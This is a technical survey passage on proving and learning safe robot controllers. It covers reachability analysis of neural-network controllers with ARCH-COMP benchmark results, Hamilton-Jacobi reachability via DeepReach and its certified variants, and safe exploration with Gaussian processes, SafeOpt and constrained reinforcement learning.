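Reachability analysis can work forward or backward. A forward reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from the given starting states. If it contains no unsafe states during the period studied, every run from those starts is safe for that period. A backward reachable set contains every state from which the robot can end up unsafe, so any start outside it is safe. The pendulum's unrecoverable states form a backward reachable set, and the earlier energy balance gave its boundary.

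Forward analysis suits a finished controller with known starting conditions. Backward analysis can find the states from which even the best controller would fail, without specifying a controller in advance.

No algorithm can compute exact reachable sets for every continuous system, so tools compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that contain every reachable state. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If it contains some, the tool can only report "unknown", because the system may never reach them. Proving that a controller is unsafe requires an actual run that reaches an unsafe state.

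### One step of set propagation

For a neural-network controller, forward analysis repeats four operations:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that shape.
3. Pass the states and actions through the dynamics, covering the time between control steps as well.
4. Enclose the result in a new shape, compare it with the unsafe states, and start again.

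The third operation can go badly wrong if the computer treats the states and actions as unrelated. Take the system

$$x' = x + 0.1u$$

with a network that computes exactly $u = -x$, and start from the interval $[0.9, 1.1]$. The network's outputs lie in $[-1.1, -0.9]$. Combining the extremes gives $0.9 - 0.11 = 0.79$ at the bottom and $1.1 - 0.09 = 1.01$ at the top, so the width grows from 0.20 to 0.22. But reaching 0.79 would take a state of 0.9 with the action that belongs to 1.1. The real closed loop is $x' = 0.9x$, and the true set is $[0.81, 0.99]$, with a width of 0.18.

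The computed width grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step while the true width shrinks by a factor of 0.9:

| Step | Computed interval | Width | True interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.200 | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.790 to 1.010 | 0.220 | 0.810 to 0.990 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.089 to 0.608 | 0.519 | 0.314 to 0.384 | 0.070 |
| 20 | −0.551 to 0.794 | 1.35 | 0.109 to 0.134 | 0.024 |

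If the requirement is that $x$ stays above zero, $x$ always meets it, but from step 12 onward the computed interval contains negative numbers, so the tool can no longer confirm that the requirement holds.

One remedy is to split the starting interval into ten pieces, each 0.02 wide. Each piece still widens by a factor of 1.1 per step, but after 20 steps the pieces together cover only 0.043 to 0.200, which is enough for the proof. However, a system with six state variables would require a million pieces at ten per dimension.

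A better remedy is to keep the link between state and action. Write the starting set as $x = 1 + 0.1a$, where $a$ is any number between −1 and 1. The action is then $u = -1 - 0.1a$, with the same $a$, and

$$x' = 1 + 0.1a - 0.1 - 0.01a = 0.9 + 0.09a,$$

which is exactly the true set. Landers and Doryab call intervals "non-relational" because they don't account for dependencies, and they recommend relational alternatives for their tighter bounds.

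The main alternatives all use shared symbols like $a$. A zonotope is a centre plus fixed multiples of several symbols. A star set adds linear constraints on the symbols, so it can be cut along a plane where a ReLU unit switches. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of symbols, so it can have curved edges. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that contains the remaining error.

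Real networks are nonlinear, so the computation always introduces some error. For example, if the input $z$ to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. It can therefore be written as $0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375b$, where $b$ is a new symbol between −1 and 1. This expression keeps the output's dependence on $z$, and only the $b$ term is approximation error. Each such unit adds a symbol, and nonlinear dynamics add more. Tools occasionally merge symbols to keep the computation manageable, but merging loses some of the dependencies, and the computed set can still grow very large over many steps.

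### What the tools can verify

Verisig, an early tool, rewrites a network of smooth units as a hybrid system so that existing hybrid-system software can analyse it. NNV, another early tool, instead passes star sets through the network. Since 2019, their developers and others have compared results in the neural-network controller category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition".

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models of the robot with zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds from α,β-CROWN, the verifier that also checks Lyapunov functions. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes a different kind of feedback, so its times can't be compared with the others. Verisig and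 NNV did not take part. NNV's most recent results are in the previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmarks and hardware.

The table gives how many seconds each tool needed for a proof. "Unsolved" means that the tool's result was inconclusive or that its team reported no result. Each team tunes its own settings, so small differences in time mean little.

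| Benchmark | States | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 99 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 405 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | Unsolved | 67 | 825 | Unsolved |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 27 |
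| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unsolved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | 227, smaller starting set | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved |

CORA proved that one quadrotor reaches a band of altitudes and is there at the end of five seconds, provided that it starts level and not rotating, with each position and velocity within 0.4 of zero. This is a weaker claim than a Lyapunov function would support, since that would cover all later times, but Li and colleagues could not prove anything for their twelve-state quadrotor using Lyapunov functions. JuliaReach proved the CORA result only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, or about a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach had to split the original set into 1,024 pieces.

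The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a benchmark is to verify. The cart and pole has four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must pass sets of states through the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this repetition makes the sets grow. CORA succeeded only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its size in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement for the lack of any full solution. JuliaReach could prove that the requirement holds when the range of starting velocities was halved.

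Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and the same task, driving around an obstacle to a goal. The standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the robust one was trained by updating the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the robust one. A designer who wants a proof may gain more by changing the training than by waiting for a faster verifier.

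The tools are also good at finding faults. On a twelve-state airplane model, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than seven seconds to find a run that breaks the requirement. CORA starts with random simulations and, when one fails, recomputes that run with sets so rounding errors cannot produce a false alarm.

Simplifying a verification problem can narrow what a proof covers. In a benchmark based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked two fixed strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together, which don't cover every sequence of choices a pilot could make. With the second strategy, they proved only one of the four starting climb rates safe and found near-collisions for the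 other three.

Small changes to the model can reverse a verification result. The other tools model the controller as holding each command until the next reading, as a real computer does, while immrax models it as reacting continuously. The single pendulum's controller meets its requirement when it holds each torque for 0.05 seconds but fails when it reacts continuously, so a proof for one timing doesn't apply to the other.

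Progress on these problems has slowed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues counted one more solved instance in 2025 than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged in 2026. Some computations got faster, though. For example, JuliaReach cut the time for its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the unsafe states. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) describes it as a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions to keep it away from the unsafe states, while the other chooses the disturbance, such as wind or a hostile aircraft, to drive the robot into them.

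Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe states, counted as negative inside them. The score of a run is the smallest value that $l$ takes along it. The value function is the score when both players play perfectly from time $t$ to the end of the horizon $T$:

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d}\,\sup_{u}\,\min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

If $V$ is above zero, some controller can keep the robot safe until $T$ against every permitted disturbance. If $V$ is zero or below, the disturbance can force a failure.

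For the pendulum, $l = 0.5 - |\theta|$. Without pushes, a rod that passes through upright at 1 radian per second can stop at 0.11 radians, so its value is 0.39. At 1.61 radians per second, it can only just stop at the 0.5-radian limit, so its value is zero. With pushes of up to 0.2 N·m, the value reaches zero at 1.55 radians per second.

The value function satisfies a differential equation:

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; l(x) - V\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

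At time $T$ no time remains, so the value equals the present distance. The solver works backward from there. The first term encodes the condition that the value stays constant when the controller and the disturbance both act optimally, and the second that the worst future distance cannot exceed the present one. The solution also gives a safe controller, which always takes the action that raises $V$ fastest under the worst disturbance.

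The standard method solves the equation on a grid, and the computation and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With 101 points per axis, as in Bansal and Tomlin's comparison grid, three dimensions require about a million values. Five require 10.5 billion, or 42 gigabytes at four bytes each, and six require more than 4 terabytes. Bansal and Tomlin therefore put the limit for using the method directly at about five dimensions. Some researchers have reached seven with very coarse grids, but numerical errors accumulate quickly.

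### Replacing the grid with a network

DeepReach stores the value function in a neural network that takes the state and time as inputs. Training does not require a supply of correct values. The computer draws random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It starts at the final time, where the answer is known, and gradually extends the training to earlier times. The network uses sine functions as its units because the equation involves slopes, which ReLU networks represent poorly.

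Bansal and Tomlin first tested the method on a pursuit between two vehicles, with three states. The error in the unsafe region was 0.43% of its volume. They then described the same pursuit with six states, three for each vehicle. The accuracy was about the same, and training took 17 hours instead of 16. This suggests that the computation needed depends on how complicated the value function is, rather than directly on the number of states.

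On a nine-state problem with one pursuer and two fleeing vehicles, DeepReach found dangers that pairwise analysis misses. The pursuer can force the two vehicles to collide with each other from positions where each could have escaped alone. Training the network for this problem took 20 hours, and training one for a ten-state problem, in which two cars pass a stranded car, took 25. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, a 2026 paper that uses DeepReach, reports that it still needs a lot of data and struggles with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics.

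A fine enough grid gives a solution with a controlled numerical error. Replacing the grid with a neural network loses that guarantee, because the network can be badly wrong between its training points. In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) studies when the learned solution converges to the true one. Convergence requires the error in the equation to go to zero everywhere, which never happens in practice.

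Overestimating the value function is much worse than underestimating it, because an overestimate makes the robot treat unsafe states as safe, while an underestimate makes it avoid some safe states. The true value function often has kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that satisfies the equation everywhere except at the kinks overestimates the value there. A small training error therefore doesn't guarantee that the states the network labels safe are safe.

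### Getting a guarantee back

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the network by simulation. They sample states from the whole region, whatever their learned value, and simulate the network's own controller from each. If any run fails, they take the highest learned value among the failures, call it $\delta$, and keep only states with values above it. They then sample again from the states that remain, until a full batch contains no failures. The batch must have at least

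$$N = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

states. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, that is 75,683. The theorem then gives near-certainty that at most 0.1% of the remaining set, by volume, is unsafe.

For three cars with nine state variables in total, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. About five of a further million samples failed, far fewer than the 0.1% the bound allows. But that bound applies to states drawn at random, and a robot that is often near the edge of the safe set may meet failing states more often. This version also leaves out the disturbance, so it no longer covers the game that made the value function attractive. A later paper by the same two researchers, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), continues the statistical approach.

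A real proof is possible for very small networks. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use the solver dReal to bound the error in the equation over the entire region. If the network is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the correct values at the final time and violates the equation by at most $\varepsilon_2$ anywhere, then

$$|V_\theta(x,t) - V(x,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T - t),$$

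where $V_\theta$ is the learned value function. Enlarging the unsafe set by this amount makes it a sound over-approximation. When the solver finds a violation, it supplies new training points, as in the loop for Lyapunov functions.

Their example has two state variables, position and speed, and a network with one layer of 16 units. The solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. After more training, the best bound it proved was 0.243, which took 92 minutes. The function that defines their starting set has a minimum of −0.5, so even the best error bound is almost half the magnitude of that minimum. The DeepReach networks have three layers of 512 units, far beyond what this method can handle.

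*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the network errs towards classifying states as unsafe. The network's form guarantees that the learned value never exceeds the current distance to danger. Training pushes the rest of the equation below zero by a margin $\varepsilon$, so that it stays negative despite small errors. An extra term prevents the trivial solution in which every state is unsafe.

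On the six-state pursuit, this cut the rate of unsafe states classified as safe from 1.2% to 0.06%. With nine states, the learned controller took over whenever the value reached zero, and 4.2% of runs ended in collision, compared with 12.6% for DeepReach and 15.5% with no protection. For a 13-state quadrotor, the improvement was smaller, from 8.1% to 5.2%. Some of those runs may have started in states from which no controller could have stayed safe.

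That explanation can't cover all the remaining failures. In the six-state pursuit, 7.8% of runs against a learned pursuer ended in collision even when they started from states known to be safe. Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution of their modified equation is safe, but the trained network violated the original condition at 1% to 3% of sampled states. So for now a designer can have a proof for a system with two state variables, a statistical guarantee for one with nine, or a better-trained network, without a proof, for one with 13.

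### Where reachability analysis stops

Most of these results cover only a few seconds. Among the benchmarks that any tool solved in full in the 2026 competition, the longest horizon is 20 seconds, for a cart on a spring. JuliaReach's 40-second docking proof needed the smaller starting set. A finite computation can prove safety for all time if a later reachable set lies inside an earlier one. In the interval example, $[-1, 1]$ maps to $[-0.9, 0.9]$, so a state that starts in $[-1, 1]$ never leaves it. Plain intervals can't prove this because they ignore the link between state and action and give $[-1.1, 1.1]$, which extends outside the starting set.

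Every proof also assumes the equations are right. Tools can include bounded disturbances, but of the competition's 12 benchmarks, only the unicycle has a disturbance in its equations, of at most 0.0001. The pendulum and airplane benchmarks set gravity to 1 instead of 9.81, which is fine for comparing tools but means the results can't be used for a particular machine. A margin can compensate for some modelling error. When Givens and colleagues changed the vehicles' speeds without giving the controller the new speeds, collision rates held steady until the mismatch was about as large as $\varepsilon$, though a larger $\varepsilon$ also made the unsafe set less accurate. All these experiments were run in simulation.

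The networks are also small. None in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest takes 12 numbers as input. Each result holds for only one fixed set of weights.

Many robots now use transformer or diffusion policies, which are hard to analyse with these methods. Transformers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and products are harder to bound tightly than sums. These policies often take camera images as input, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains about 150,000 numbers. The analyst would also need a model of every image the camera could produce from a set of states, and nobody has an accurate one for an ordinary kitchen.

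A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action by running its network several times. At ten passes per action, 50 actions require 500 passes. The cart-and-pole problem required as many, and most of the tools failed on it even though its network was far smaller. The noise is also an extra input, so a proof must either cover all its possible values or give only a probabilistic guarantee. CROWN-Reach's underlying library can already bound networks with residual blocks and custom operators, which are some of the parts these policies need. The competition has no benchmark that puts a transformer or diffusion policy in a closed loop.

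## Exploring safely with a learned model of the robot

Every proof so far has started from equations that somebody supplied. Without good equations, the robot must learn a model from data, but collecting data means trying actions that nobody can prove safe without a model. Methods for safe exploration therefore begin with a controller or region that an engineer supplies and that is already trustworthy. The robot collects data there, and the data justify going a little further.

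### Why cautious movements teach so little

A robot's movements must be varied enough to identify its dynamics, a requirement that adaptive control calls persistent excitation. Suppose each measurement has the form $y_k = \varphi_k^{\top}w$, where $\varphi_k$ lists known quantities at step $k$ and $w$ lists unknown constants. The movements are persistently exciting if, for some window length $N$ and some $\alpha > 0$,

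$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} \varphi_k\varphi_k^{\top} \succeq \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In words, every window of $N$ steps provides a minimum amount of information about each constant and each combination of constants. Each window has to provide new information because the constants may change, for example when the robot picks up a load.

Good control can remove this information from the data. Take the earlier system $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$ with the stabilising action $u_k = -0.488x_k$, and suppose the coefficients 1.2 and 1 are unknown. The state shrinks by about 29% per step. The model $x_{k+1} = 0.956x_k + 0.5u_k$ also fits these data perfectly, but it predicts that the state would settle with the motor off, when it would actually grow by 20% per step. More data of the same kind cannot correct the mistake, because the action is always the same multiple of the state, but adding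 a small independent test signal to the action would.

For the pendulum, the more informative states are also the riskier ones. Suppose its torque readings are accurate to 0.05 N·m and the weight is unknown. At 0.01 radians from upright, gravity exerts only about 0.1 N·m, so one reading determines the weight to within about half a kilogram. At 0.3 radians, one reading determines it to within 17 grams. A robot that stayed at 0.01 radians would need to average nearly 900 readings to match that precision.

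### A prediction with an error band

A Gaussian process tells the learner where its data are too thin. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of smooth functions, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. After some measurements $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction and its variance at a new input $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

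Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the measured inputs, and $K$ those among the measured inputs.

In this example, the unknown function is the error in the pendulum's modelled torque at each angle, with a standard deviation of 1 N·m before any data. The kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/0.08)$ relates angles up to a few tenths of a radian apart. The robot measures an error of 0.3 N·m at 0.1 radians, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 N·m. The predicted error at that angle, plus or minus one standard deviation, becomes 0.30 ± 0.10 N·m. At 0.2 radians it is 0.26 ± 0.48 N·m. At 0.5 radians it is 0.04 ± 0.99 N·m, so the measurement provides almost no information about the error there.

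The learner then uses the band $\mu(x) \pm \beta s(x)$. The formulas always produce a band, but only certain assumptions make it a guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the learner observes the full state, that the noise has no heavy tails, and that the unknown function has a norm of at most $B$ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. That space contains functions made by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape. One bump of height 3 has norm 3 with the kernel above, and a function that changes sharply over short distances has a large norm. Under these assumptions the true function lies inside the band everywhere, after any number of measurements, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

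$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\gamma_n$ measures how much the data can reveal about the function.

With $B = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\gamma_n = 15$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta_n$ is about 2.7. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) relies on an older formula, which gives more than 1,200 standard deviations for the same values and 50 measurements. No robot could explore with a band that wide, so the tighter formula has made a large practical difference.

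A model without an uncertainty band can be dangerous. In the experiments in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), a pendulum model with the wrong mass and friction gave a "safe" region that included unsafe states. The method that used a Gaussian process to model the error started from within 5 degrees of upright and gave a conservative estimate of the safe region.

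### SafeOpt: enlarging a set of safe settings

Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm treats each whole run of the robot as one experiment, without modeling the dynamics. The experiment takes a setting $x$, such as a controller gain, and returns a noisy score $f(x)$. No run may score below a threshold $h$. The user supplies a kernel, a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the score, and at least one safe setting to start from.

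After each run the algorithm uses the band to compute a lower bound $\ell(x)$ on the score of every setting. It adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h.$$

For the pendulum, let the score be the smallest distance from the 0.5-radian limit during a run, with $h = 0$, and rescale the gain to run from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.4 at a gain of 0.5 and $L = 2$, every gain within 0.2 is safe, so the robot may try gains from 0.3 to 0.7. If it tries 0.7 and the lower bound there is 0.3, the safe set extends to 0.85. If the lower bound at 0.85 is only 0.1, the next extension is just 0.05. The steps become shorter as the robot approaches danger, provided that $L$ is right. If the true value of $L$ were 5, only gains within 0.08 of the first would have been guaranteed safe, and the run at 0.7 might have dropped the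 rod.

The algorithm runs the setting with the widest band among those that might enlarge the safe set or might still be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ no run scores below the threshold. They also prove that after a finite number of runs the algorithm finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt wastes some runs because it enlarges the safe set in every direction, including directions it already knows to be suboptimal, and proposes a more targeted rule.

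The first tests of the method used movie recommendations and spinal cord stimulation, but roboticists soon adapted it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped the Lipschitz constant and accepted any setting whose lower bound was above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allowed several safety constraints separate from the score, since a fast flight can be unsafe. In all these versions, a setting counts as safe only for the task the robot practised, and the robot must return to its starting position before each run.

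### Enlarging a certified region of states

Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the same idea to states, and so could certify a region from which the robot recovers, whatever it was doing before. They split the dynamics into a part the engineer knows and an error that a Gaussian process learns:

$$x_{k+1} = f_0(x_k,u_k) + g(x_k,u_k).$$

The engineer also supplies a Lyapunov function $v$ and a policy that stabilises the robot in some small region. The method then repeats these steps:

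1. At each grid state, compute the highest value that $v$ could plausibly take after the next step, $v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\beta s(x,u)$.
2. Accept the state if this value is below $v(x) - L\tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and $L$ is the constant worked out earlier for the change in $v$.
3. Find the largest $c$ for which the method accepts every grid state with $v \le c$. Those states form the certified region.
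4. Among the state-action pairs that are sure to keep the robot inside the region, pick the one with the widest band, take the measurement there and update the model.
5. Adjust the policy to improve performance and start again.

Uncertainty and the grid both reduce the margin. Suppose the model predicts that $v$ falls by 0.03 at some state, with $L = 6$ and $\tau = 0.002$. The grid accounts for $L\tau = 0.012$ of this, leaving 0.018 for the model's error. With $L_v = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the method accepts the state only if the standard deviation there is below 0.009.

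Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that three guarantees hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$ for an idealised version of the algorithm. The certified region stays within the true one, no measurement takes the robot out of the true region, and after finitely many measurements the robot has explored at least as much as a learner that started from the same place and knew the next value of $v$ to within $\varepsilon$. The practical version keeps the first two guarantees but not the third.

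They tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum. The starting model was linear, underestimated the mass and ignored friction, so the policy based on it pushed too weakly and worked only close to upright. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, the neural-network policy performed far better than the starting policy, and the pendulum had never fallen. They used the learner's estimate of future cost as $v$. As the discounting example showed, such an estimate can fail to be a Lyapunov function, but the grid check would then reject it.

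In this experiment they fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical values made learning too slow. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the theorem's because it holds for each state separately rather than for all states at once.

The grid limits the method to small systems. With $\tau = 0.002$, measured as the sum of the differences in each coordinate, covering the range from −1 to 1 in four state variables takes 16 trillion points. At a billion points a second, checking them takes more than four hours after every change of policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues reply that the check need not run in real time, since the robot can keep using its last certified policy indefinitely, but with twelve variables the check would still take too long.

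### Limiting the expected cost instead

Most research on safe reinforcement learning puts a limit on expected cost, which gives the weakest of the three levels of guarantee described earlier. Researchers call the problem of maximising reward within this limit a constrained Markov decision process. One common algorithm maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and raises $\lambda$ while the cost is over the limit.

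This method raises $\lambda$ only after the robot has gone over budget. Suppose the budget is 5, the cost is 10, and each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.05 times the excess. If the unsafe behaviour stops only when $\lambda$ reaches 2, that takes at least eight updates, and the robot goes over budget while collecting data for all of them. Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead keeps each policy change small and requires the estimated cost of the new policy to stay within budget. This is an improvement, but the estimate can be wrong, and the guarantee still applies only to the average cost.

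Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite violation counts from earlier studies of four-legged robots. One constrained algorithm had about 1,300 violations per 1,000 training episodes, a second, CRPO, had about 960, and a more risk-averse variant of CRPO had about 300. In their own simulation of a 60 kg quadruped, CRPO had none in 25,000 steps. The number of violations clearly depends on the task and on tuning. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings by a grid search, which on a real robot would have required many more training runs, and those runs would have had violations too.

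Constrained learning can still produce a final policy that rarely violates its constraints. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no hard-constraint violations in 5,000 evaluation episodes. A policy trained without the soft constraints exceeded its knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the full method. These figures describe trained policies, so they are not evidence that a robot could learn this way on its own hardware.

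The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 corrects unsafe actions before they cause a violation. It learns from recorded random actions how each action changes a safety signal over the next step, then replaces any action that would push the signal past its limit with the nearest one that would not. Recording those actions on a real pendulum is a problem because random torques soon make it fall. Looking only one step ahead may also be too short. Suppose the signal is the rod's angle, and the rod is at 0.4 radians, moving outward at 0.5 radians per second. The layer does nothing because the angle will be only about 0.41 radians after one step, but no torque can keep the rod from falling any more. The energy-based barrier function described earlier would be a better signal, but computing it requires knowing the weight.

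### Learning on real robots

Recent experiments show that robots can learn on their own hardware with few or no accidents. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm related to SafeOpt to tune two controller gains for a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a turning arm.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained the 60 kg quadruped to walk without any model of its dynamics. Their method reduces the weight on forward speed as the body tilts. When only one kind of tilt matters, the weight is one minus the square of the ratio of the estimated tilt to its limit. With a limit of 0.2 radians, the weight is 0.75 at a tilt of 0.1 radians and 0.19 at 0.18 radians.

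Two teams at ETH Zurich taught a small race car, controlled 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tyres. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. Before each action, they add the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action with an estimate of 5 may go ahead, but an estimate of 7 makes the cautious policy take over immediately.

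Vignola, Lee and colleagues (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) train several models of the car and require the policy to stay within budget in all of them. They also require each run to collect a minimum amount of information, a condition closely related to persistent excitation. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest expected reward is already informative enough.

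| Work | Robot and starting point | Learning on hardware | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokmak and colleagues | Rotary pendulum, one safe pair of gains | 30 runs | All runs safe | Clearly better control |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | 60 kg quadruped, standing still | 5 trials of 300 episodes, about an hour each | No falls, tilt within limits | 0.1 m/s after 10 minutes, 0.3 m/s after 40 |
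| Wendl and colleagues | Race car, policy from a simulator | 5 repetitions | Average cost within budget throughout | Reward about doubled |
| Vignola and colleagues | Race car, 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving | 3 repetitions of 75 episodes | Average cost within budget throughout | Better than the starting policy |

The samples are small. With no falls in five trials, the true fall rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The quadruped wore slack ropes in case it fell, and a person turned it round when it neared the edge of the test area. For the race car, "safe" is defined loosely. Vignola and colleagues limit the energy lost in collisions, and their limit allows light contact with the tyres.

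Only Vignola and colleagues also ran a less cautious learner on the same hardware. It started from the same data but applied the budget only to the models' average prediction, and had higher costs during training. For the other robots, comparisons with unsafe learners come from simulation. When the simulated quadruped learned from speed alone, it tilted by more than 30 degrees, and its estimated probability of violating the limits was 0.85. The cautious version broke a limit once in 50,000 steps. Both reached about 0.6 m/s, so caution did not reduce final speed on that task. With a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable, the same method could not rule out falls.

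### Where the starting point and the constants come from

Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge or assumptions. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions, because the learner would not know where to begin. The method of Vignola and colleagues requires a policy that stays within budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the engineer considers possible, which is close to requiring a robust controller before learning starts.

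The best reply is that the first controller can perform badly as long as it is safe. The quadruped began by standing still, and the 25,000 recorded steps for the race car amount to about seven minutes of safe but suboptimal driving. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that most models are accurate near the resting point, even if they are poor elsewhere. This reply is convincing for machines that can safely stand still or move slowly, but weaker for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to fly reasonably well from the start.

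The constants $B$ and $L$ are a harder problem, because measurements alone cannot confirm them. Tokmak and colleagues test SafeOpt with different assumed bounds on an artificial function whose norm is 5. With a bound of 1, it made unsafe trials, and with a bound of 25, it stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the runs allowed. They also explain why the score tends to change most sharply near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. The system $x_{k+1} = ax_k$ settles if $a$ is 0.9999 and grows without limit if $a$ is 1.0001, so a tiny change in a controller can turn a good score into a terrible one.

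Tokmak and colleagues solve this by estimating the norm from the data. In each round, the computer generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, ranks their norms, and picks a bound near the top of the ranking. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the bound was too low only twice. With their settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that all trials are safe with probability at least 89%, which is too low for a robot that could injure someone. The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and they concede that this imposes prior knowledge in another form.

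*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) avoids the norm and requires only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise. Tokmak and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate, which is true for a black-box score. For a dynamics model, though, an engineer can sometimes derive one from physics. If weighing the pendulum shows that its mass is below 1.5 kg, gravity's torque cannot change by more than 14.7 N·m per radian.

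### Larger robots and regions out of reach

SafeOpt usually searches a grid of combinations of settings, so it becomes impractical with more than a few settings. In simulations with six and eight settings, Tokmak and colleagues found that it barely explored, even when they assumed a small norm. Their version uses finer grids in small cubes around the combinations it has already tried, and it improved performance on both tasks. But it adjusted only a constant correction to each motor command, not the thousands of weights in the policy network. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids the grid by choosing the most informative safe combination directly from the Gaussian process.

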